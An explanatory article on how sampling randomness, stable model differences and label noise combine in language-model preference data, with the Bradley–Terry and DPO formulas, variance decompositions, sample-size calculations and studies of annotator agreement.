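# Sampling noise and genuine behavioral differences in preference data

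## What is being compared when both responses come from one model?

Preference data are collections of judgments about which of two texts is better. Developers use them late in training, once a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to push it toward answers that people favor. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. Some labels come from people, but often they come from a second language model, known as a judge.

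In many datasets, the same model wrote both responses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different responses. One may well be better, but the difference need not reflect anything lasting about the model, even though it is easy to assume that it does.

### How one model produces two responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard rule for turning logits into probabilities:

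$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Here $v$ is a candidate token, $z_v$ is its logit, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the software draws from the model's unmodified distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the top-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. $T = 0$ stands for greedy decoding, which always takes the top token.

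The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ is called the model's policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so when two draws differ at the first word, one can end up as a refusal and the other as a full answer.

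Suppose a model refuses a certain borderline request 30% of the time. If two responses are sampled independently, both will be refusals in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), both will be answers in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and one will be a refusal and the other an answer in 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The same model, with the same disposition, produces both responses in these mixed pairs, but a reader who saw only such pairs might think that a cautious model and a permissive one had written them.

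Real models sometimes refuse a request in one sample and comply with it in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. One request for a copyrighted passage received 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones.

The 30% refusal rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so it can change while the model's parameters stay the same. If the choice to refuse depended on a single token with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square both probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. The refusal rate would fall to about 16% and the share of mixed pairs to about 26%. Greedy decoding would, in principle, produce no refusals.

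### How pairs get their labels

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic paid workers to chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. The workers picked the more helpful and honest response or, when their task was to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The two responses could come from one model or from two, but a single model produced the responses in a base set of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

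The workers also recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so training treated clear and modest preferences the same. This is common practice. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert describes how developers collect ratings on five- or eight-point scales and then reduce them to a binary signal. As an example of how noisy such comparisons get, he also shows two answers with nearly the same content that ChatGPT once offered him side by side. They came from different test versions of ChatGPT, so even responses from different models can be almost identical.

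The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a current example with a judge. For each prompt, the developers drew four responses at temperature 1.0 from the model they were about to train. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The developers kept the pair only if the best score exceeded 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2 points. (Safety prompts had a separate scale and looser thresholds.) They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The final dataset for the smaller of their two models had 154,561 pairs.

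Two draws from the model that refuses 30% of the time give one refusal and one answer 42% of the time. Four draws include at least one of each about 75% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴ − 0.7⁴). If the judge scores refusals and answers far apart, picking the best and worst of four therefore yields many more mixed pairs than drawing two, even though the model hasn't changed.

Other datasets pair responses from different models. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), the responses in the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model, come from a pool of 22 models. In half the pairs for Olmo 3, another open model, the chosen response comes from the large Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model. Some cases fall in between. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers produced chosen responses for safety prompts by using a system prompt, a standing instruction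 placed before the conversation, to make their own model refuse. The same model can then write both responses, but the difference between them is deliberate. Counting these as same-model pairs in the strict sense would be misleading, because those are independent draws from one model given one prompt.

### What training does with a label

The older route from labels to a better model goes through a reward model. This is usually a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that returns a single number, a score $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with labels, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

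$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. At a gap of 0, the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and about 88% at a gap of 2. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the likelihood of the labels unchanged, so pairwise labels can never determine an absolute level of quality.

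Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Training does this by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other. The formula fits reasonably well on average. Anthropic's researchers compared predicted with actual accuracy and found the scores very well calibrated for helpfulness, and slightly underconfident when they mixed in harmfulness data. But they pooled several kinds of pairs, so their check doesn't show how well the formula fits same-model pairs alone.

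Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the separate reward model. For the penalized objective, they showed, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the reward determine each other:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

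Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that depends on the prompt alone. It is also far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the reward gap. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

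$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $h_\theta$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the log probability of a response, compared with the reference policy. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, compared with where they started. The loss does not depend on why the two responses differ. Each pair's weight in an update depends on how wrongly the current model orders its two responses. At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses, so every pair has the same weight, whether its label records an obvious difference or a toss-up.

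### On-policy and off-policy data

Preference data are on-policy when the responses came from the current or a very recent version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they came from other models, people, or much older versions of the model.

The term "on-policy" is used in stricter and looser senses. Zhao and colleagues require responses to come from the current policy, so even replayed text from its earlier versions counts as off-policy. Lambert describes a looser convention among people who work with preference data, who accept responses from the current family of models. The LLM-jp-4 pairs came from the model that DPO then started to train, but the model changed with the first update while the pairs stayed fixed for two passes through the data. They therefore soon stopped being on-policy in the strict sense, though they still qualify under the looser convention. The version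 of DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to the strict sense because it draws a new batch of responses from the updated model each round.

Same-model pairs can be off-policy. For example, two responses sampled from GPT-4o form a same-model pair, but they are off-policy data when used to train a Llama model.

### Three sources of a label

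A label can favor one response because the two models differ in a stable way, because of the luck of the draw, or because of something in the labeling. A little notation separates them. Let $\mu_A(x)$ be the average score of model A's responses to prompt $x$, over many draws, and let $e_A$ be the amount by which one particular response lies above or below that average. Do the same for model B. The reward gap between one response from each is then

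$$r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B) = \big[\mu_A(x) - \mu_B(x)\big] + \big[e_A - e_B\big]$$

The first bracket is the stable difference between the models on this prompt, and the second is sampling variation. Label noise is added later, when a person or a judge turns the gap into a choice. When A and B are the same model, the first bracket is exactly zero, so the whole gap is sampling variation, however large it is.

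The first bracket's effect appears when the 30% refuser is paired with another model that refuses the same request 60% of the time. Then 54% of pairs are mixed, not much more than the 42% for two responses from the 30% refuser. The difference shows more clearly in which model refuses, which is the stricter one in 78% of the mixed pairs and the more permissive one in the other 22%. A single pair can therefore suggest the wrong model is stricter, and it takes many pairs to show the stable difference. When both responses come from one model, each is equally likely to be the refusal in a mixed pair, no matter how many pairs are collected.

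Label noise has several causes, including inconsistency in the judge. In Larsen's study, which labeled responses for refusal rather than preference, one model sometimes gave the same response five times, identical to the byte, and the judge still labeled the copies inconsistently for 9 of 154 prompts. Human labels can also be noisy for reasons other than inattention. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They think training on the second group's answers can be defensible, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish between these causes. One extension that Liu and colleagues review multiplies the reward gap by a reliability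 parameter for each annotator. This separates careful labelers from careless ones but still treats every departure from the reward ordering as random.

### Quality and disposition

Two draws from one model can show a real difference in quality. If one draw answers a legitimate request and the other refuses it, only the answer serves the user, and careful annotators may all agree on that. But there is no difference in disposition, because the same policy produced both texts and its probabilities did not change between draws.

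Whether the difference between the two responses counts as noise depends on the purpose. It is noise to someone studying the model's character, who wants the refusal rate and can estimate it by counting refusals over many draws, without preference labels. The share of mixed pairs, with one refusal and one answer, is ambiguous because models that refuse 30% and 70% of the time both produce 42%. But a mixed pair may be useful to someone who wants better answers, since it contains two responses the model can already write and a label for the one it should write more often. Training on enough such labels can change the refusal rate, and therefore the model's disposition.

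A model's rate of some behavior on one prompt is also weak evidence about its character. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes whether a model gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt from how much its preferences vary across altered versions of that prompt. A model's refusal rate could hold steady at 30% on one wording and be close to zero on a paraphrase. The dispositions that matter for a model's character are tendencies across many samples and many prompts, but a single preference pair contains only two samples from one prompt.

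## How large is sampling variation, and how can it be told from a stable difference?

Two samples cannot show how much a model varies, but a few thousand can. The usual method is to score every response and ask how much of the spread in the scores comes from the choice of model, how much from the prompt and how much from chance. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, write each score as a sum:

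$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

$Y_{mpr}$ is the score of draw $r$ from model $m$ on prompt $p$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average across all prompts is above or below $\mu$, and the prompt effect $\beta_p$ is how far prompt $p$'s average across all models is above or below $\mu$. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ accounts for model $m$ doing unusually well or badly on prompt $p$. The residual $\varepsilon_{mpr}$ varies between draws from the same model on the same prompt. The variances of these last four terms are $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{int}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$.

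### What is left in a pair

The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so $\mu$ and $\beta_p$ drop out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the same model wrote both, the model effect and the interaction drop out as well:

$$Y_1 - Y_2 = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1 - Y_2)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$$

The 2 appears because each of the two independent draws brings its own luck. For two different models picked at random from the same pool, the expected squared difference is larger:

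$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_A - Y_B)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{int}} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$$

Same-model pairs offer a direct way to measure chance, since half their average squared difference is an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$.

### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues estimated all four variances with the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, in this case a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt, including a plain instruction, one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and one full of typing errors. In December 2025 they collected 100 responses to each prompt from each of 12 models, 12,000 in all. Each response was a list of ideas, and an automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5. A response's originality was the average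 rating of its ideas, and its fluency was the number of ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Within-model draw | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The interaction for fluency is what the other three leave over.)

The rows other than the prompt row show what makes up the difference within a cross-model pair. Sampling accounts for 10.56 of the remaining 63.57 points for originality, or about 17% of the expected squared difference, and 33.70 of 95.78 points for fluency, or about 35%. Squaring makes sampling's share look smaller. Square roots put the gaps back in ordinary units, where the typical gap between two draws from one model is about 41% as large as the typical gap between two models' responses for originality, and about 59% for fluency.

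Those figures assume that nobody has selected the pairs. The LLM-jp developers kept the best and worst of four draws, which widens the gap. If scores follow a bell curve, the squared difference between the best and worst of four averages about $5\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ instead of $2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$. With the variances above, the squared same-model gap would reach about 42% of the cross-model one for originality and 88% for fluency, though the fluency figure is rough because idea counts are far from bell-shaped. A wide gap between two responses is therefore poor evidence that different models wrote them.

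The averages also hide large differences between pairs of models. On the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 both averaged 3.50 for originality, so any gap in originality between their responses to it is almost entirely due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.03 (standard deviation 0.10) and Gemma 3 27B averaged 3.30 (standard deviation 0.04), so sampling accounts for only about 2% of the expected squared difference between their responses.

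Within-model variation in fluency is even more uneven across models. On the plain prompt, GPT 5.1 averaged 216 ideas with a standard deviation of 132, while Mistral Nemo averaged 11 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Squaring the standard deviations that Haase and colleagues list for every model and prompt shows that GPT 5.1 and the two versions of Qwen 3 235B account for more than 90% of the within-model variance in fluency. The 35% is therefore an average across models, most of which are quite steady and a few of which vary greatly. For GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 alone on the plain prompt, sampling accounts for about 92% of the variance in fluency.

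It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to preference data. The evidence comes from one creative task with one object, and the ten prompts are rewordings of a single request, whereas a preference dataset covers thousands of unrelated ones. The scorer is automatic and gives longer ideas somewhat higher marks. Averaging over a list also removes much of the chance variation. The responses contained about 48 ideas on average, and the score for a single idea would surely vary more than the mean of 48, so the 10.56% is probably low.

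The model share also depends on which models are compared. Twelve models from eight companies differ more than two successive versions of one model would, and replacing them with closely related models would raise the share due to sampling. The published confidence intervals, such as 9.96% to 10.94% for the within-model share of originality, don't account for the choice of models, because Haase and colleagues computed them by resampling responses while keeping the same models and prompts. Since they used each provider's default settings, the model effect includes differences in temperature and hidden instructions, while the within-model term includes disturbances such as server load.

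### Where the variation sits

For a yes-or-no behavior such as refusing, the within-model variance on a prompt is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal rate. The variance is 0.21 at a refusal rate of 30%, 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. A model that almost always or almost never refuses therefore has little sampling variation.

When Larsen repeated harmful requests, sampling variation differed widely between prompts. At temperature 1.0, five draws produced more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) for between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 responses shared a label. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the requests about self-harm were. A single draw from that model at temperature 1.0 matched the majority label of five draws for 90.3% of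 prompts.

One draw is therefore a decent guide to the model's behavior on most prompts but a bad one on borderline prompts. Two draws on a borderline prompt are the most likely to produce one refusal and one answer, so these prompts will be heavily overrepresented among the mixed pairs in a same-model dataset.

Some of the variation comes from scoring rather than from the model. An inconsistent scorer adds to $\varepsilon$, as would annotators who disagree. When Larsen kept only responses that two different judges had labeled alike, the share of prompts with changing labels across all 20 settings fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating this drop as the size of the judge's error, because the responses that judges dispute are often the ones where the model's behavior really did vary. Scoring the same response several times isolates the scorer's contribution more cleanly.

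### Two kinds of noise in a comparison

Refusals and creative lists are two narrow cases. Tests with right and wrong answers offer far more data, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used them to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models. Let $A(x,\epsilon)$ be model A's score on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When both models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between them splits in two:

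$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A - B] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A - B]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A - B]\big]$$

The first term measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question, after averaging out the randomness in their answers to each question. Wang calls this data noise, because a different set of questions would have given a different average gap. The second term, prediction noise, comes from drawing different answers to the same question.

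These two terms are the interaction and the within-model draw from the earlier statistical model. Neither includes the model effect, which is the average gap the comparison is meant to find. If A and B are the same model, the first term is zero and the second is twice the within-model variance, as before.

Wang's first main finding is that the total variance is easy to predict. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models of similar ability is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their accuracy. With 500 questions and models near 50% accuracy, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance deviation) is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap has to exceed about 4.4 points to pass the conventional 5% significance test. The approximation works because models of similar ability tend to do well or badly on the same questions.

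The second finding, that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, bears more directly on sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the smallest gap between two models that can be detected without pairing the questions is about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging over many draws reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software repair tasks. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

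Lowering the temperature mostly changes where the noise comes from rather than reducing it. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At the lower temperature, a model tends to give the same answer each time it is asked a question, so more of the variation in its score comes from which questions were on the test.

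All of Wang's data concern correctness, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of scores. Haase and colleagues' figures partly fit the pattern. Their within-model variance is about three times the interaction variance for fluency but slightly smaller than the interaction variance for originality, so averaging over more draws would help less for originality.

### Sensitivity to wording

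*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) compared the effect of rewording with sampling variation and with the differences between models. The researchers asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. For each model and question, they computed one standard deviation over ten repeats of a fixed prompt and another over 30 rewordings of the instructions. They added the two and divided the sum by the spread of the models' average answers.

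The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), and its median was 0.87. The highest ratio was 5.56, for a small Arabic-oriented model on the abortion question. Based on the listed values, sampling alone exceeded the spread between models in about a fifth of the combinations, so the rewordings account for many of the ratios above 1.

The ratio overstates the combined noise if the two sources are independent, because it adds their standard deviations. For the three commercial models, it also understates the noise, because the repeats did not capture all of the randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows no sampling variation only because of how it was queried, and its answer differed from its reference answer on 25 of 29 rewordings of a question about homosexuality. Most of the other models are small and several are old, so the 42% can't be generalized to current large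 models. A ratio above 1 means that one answer to one wording is too little to detect a stable difference between the models, though there may still be one.

Other work gives very different estimates of the effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces and paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. These alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance, and a single type of alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. But the study ran each version only once, so the variance figure includes sampling variation and is an upper limit on the effect of wording alone.

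Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeated his runs and found that prompt wording contributed just 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. He had left out a fifth version of the prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The effect of wording seems to depend heavily on whether the rewordings ask for the same thing.

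### Testing for a stable difference

If some preference pairs lead a reader to suspect that model A refuses more than model B, those same pairs can't be used to test the suspicion. Suppose A and B are the same model, with a 30% chance of refusing each of 100 prompts. On about 21 of those prompts, A will refuse and B will answer. A reader who picks out only those 21 will see a perfect difference, but if both models are sampled again on the same prompts, each should refuse about 30% of them.

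Fresh draws remove the luck of the first sample, but they don't make the prompts typical. Model A may truly refuse more on the 21 prompts and less on others, and such an interaction is little evidence of its overall disposition. The test therefore needs held-out prompts, chosen before anyone has seen how either model answers them, with several wordings of each request if the claim is meant to hold across wordings. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeated queries, likewise distinguishes token-level chance, which averages out when a query is repeated, from variation across prompts, which requires a sample of prompts. It also warns that unannounced changes to a model can look like noise, so both models' responses should be collected in the same period and with the same settings.

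Both models should answer the same prompts. In Haase and colleagues' data on originality, comparing two models on separate sets of prompts would leave 59.06 points of noise from the prompt effect, the interaction and the draw. Using the same prompts removes the prompt effect and leaves 22.63 points, a reduction of 62%. For fluency the reduction is only about 9%, because the prompts barely affected it.

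The analysis then takes one number from each prompt, the difference between the two models' average scores, and asks whether the mean of these differences is further from zero than chance would explain. With $P$ prompts and $R$ draws per model on each, the variance of that mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{1}{P}\left[\tau^2 + \frac{v_A + v_B}{R}\right]$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true difference across prompts, which equals $2\sigma^2_{\text{int}}$ in the earlier model, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the average within-model variances. More draws per prompt shrink only the second term, so they can't make up for having only 20 prompts. Treating 50 draws on each of those prompts as 1,000 independent observations gives far too much confidence.

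Published comparisons make this mistake. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks and reports error margins based only on reruns of those tasks. Among the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, the published margins did not overlap for 4 pairs. After he allowed for variation across tasks and across the software that runs the models, the margins overlapped for all 16.

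For outcomes such as refusals, a mixed model can estimate all the parts at once from the raw yes-or-no data. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of analysis in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. With only a few draws per prompt, the estimate of $\tau^2$ also needs a correction, because each model's average on a prompt still contains some sampling noise, so even two identical models will seem to differ from prompt to prompt. In Wang's check with five draws per question, omitting the correction put the estimate off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

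Some differences between models don't reduce to one score. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and turned every response into a vector representing its meaning. The distance between two models was 1 minus the average cosine similarity between their responses, and it ranged from 0.159 to 0.388. Two identical models would not get a distance of zero by this measure, because two draws from one model differ in meaning too. Tieman and Markou compute that within-model distance separately. Subtracting the average of the two models' within-model distances from the distance between them leaves the stable part:

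$$d_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{AA} + d_{BB}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average vectors of the two models' responses to a prompt. This is zero when the averages coincide, however scattered the individual responses are.

### How many draws it takes

The simplest case is one prompt and two refusal rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$. The standard approximation for the number of draws needed from each model is

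$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is 7.85. Telling a 30% refusal rate from a 40% one then takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 353$$

draws per model. The gap enters as a square, so smaller differences quickly become expensive. Telling 30% from 60% takes about 40 draws per model, and telling 30% from 35% takes almost 1,400. A preference dataset with two or four draws per prompt is nowhere near any of these.

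The 353 draws settle the matter for one prompt only. For a claim about prompts in general, the formula for $\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D})$ gives the number of prompts. Suppose that the average rates are again 30% and 40%, and that the true difference varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. This last figure is an assumption, and a pilot study would have to supply the real one. Keeping 0.45 as the sum of the within-model variances, which is the most it can be at these average rates, gives:

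| Draws per model on each prompt | Prompts needed | Total draws per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 103 | 515 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

Under these assumptions, 385 prompts with one draw each support a general claim and require only slightly more draws than the 353 on a single prompt. Spreading the draws across prompts is better when new prompts are easy to obtain. Repeated draws are useful when good prompts are scarce, or when someone wants to know how each model behaves on a particular prompt. Separating sampling variation from the interaction also requires at least two draws on some of the prompts.

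With enough draws, almost any two models will show a statistically significant difference on something. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Enough sampling will establish that they differ, though few users would notice. The size of the difference, with its margin of error, is more informative than whether it is statistically significant.

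## How far do annotators agree on such pairs?

An automatic scorer can rate two draws a tenth of a point apart when a person asked to choose between them sees no meaningful difference. Annotators often disagree about preference pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each label is partly random, so much of this disagreement would occur even if every annotator were careful.

### What the Bradley–Terry model predicts

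Take two annotators who label the same pair independently. Each prefers the higher-scoring response with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. They agree if both choose that response or both choose the other one:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)^2$$

| Reward gap | One annotator picks the higher-scoring response | Two annotators agree | Four annotators are unanimous |
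|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 29% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 82% |

At a gap of 1, two annotators with identical standards and full attention agree only 61% of the time. For small gaps, the agreement rate $A$ is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta^2/8$, so halving the gap removes about three quarters of the agreement above chance.

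Random draws from one model produce score gaps of many sizes. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $A$ over random pairs of draws gives an expected agreement of about 64%. If the second response comes from another model with the same spread and an average score 2 points higher, expected agreement rises to about 77%. Same-model pairs should therefore produce less agreement if other things are equal. Often they aren't, and an erratic model can yield clearer comparisons than two steady models of similar quality.

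The agreement rate for a whole dataset also doesn't show how the gaps vary from pair to pair. A rate of 73% could mean that every pair has a gap of about 1.7, or that 46% of the pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups.

### Agreement and the size of the gap

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Most pairs got one label, but some got many. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two pairs that each received 22 votes. One pair, in which both summaries asked whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, split 11–11. The other went 22–0, and the losing summary garbled what the writer's friends thought of her relationship. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends largely on the difference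 in quality. Even 22 votes give only a rough estimate of that difference, since an 11–11 split is compatible with any gap between about −0.9 and 0.9.

OpenAI's data also suggest that many pairs had a real but modest difference, which one label often misses. On pairs with enough labels, using the majority vote of three labelers instead of one label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The Bradley–Terry model would predict about 78% if every pair had the same moderate difference. If the data were a mix of obvious pairs and pure toss-ups, a majority vote wouldn't raise agreement at all.

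Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and averaged their estimates of the gap between the responses in each pair. They sorted held-out pairs by estimated gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4's label matched the human label on 95.6% of the pairs with the largest estimated gaps and on 54.4% of those with a gap near zero. In one pair with almost no gap, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other asked what kind of program the user was looking for.

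GPT-4 matched the human label on only 16.4% of the pairs where the reward models most strongly contradicted it. Many of those labels are probably mistakes rather than close calls. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, so this isn't a clean measure of human error.

The same pattern appears when every pair comes from two different systems. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts compare long research reports from six systems, several of them close in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the researchers kept only one good, one middling and one poor system.

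### When one model wrote both responses

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how often two groups of annotators agreed on 209 pairs of responses, all written by Baichuan2-13B, an open model. One group was trained in-house staff, and the other was hired from the general public. Each group could call the first response better, the second better, or the two equal. Their labels matched on 70% of the pairs and were opposite on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called the responses equal and the other preferred one of them.

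With ties set aside, the groups matched on 77% of the pairs and gave opposite labels on 6.5%. So when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92% of the time, far above the 64% in the bell-curve example. The groups probably marked many of the closest pairs as ties, and the prompts included mathematics and logic problems, where one sampled response may be wrong. Same-model pairs can contain differences that nearly everyone recognizes.

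Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 85 of the pairs, chosen because the two human groups disagreed on them. It matched the in-house group on 64%. They compare this with the 70% as evidence that AI labels are less reliable, but the comparison isn't valid because of how the 85 pairs were chosen.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), asked labelers to choose the best of four texts. The researchers themselves agreed on the best one about 60% of the time, and they attributed their disagreement to the similarity of outputs sampled from a single policy. Guessing among four options would give 25% agreement. A rate of 60% would be expected if a favorite received about 76% of the choices and the other three shared the rest equally.

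The researchers agreed with their hired labelers less often, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the sentiment of short passages. If the texts were comparable, the similarity between them can't explain that drop. The two groups may have understood the task differently, or the labelers may have been less careful.

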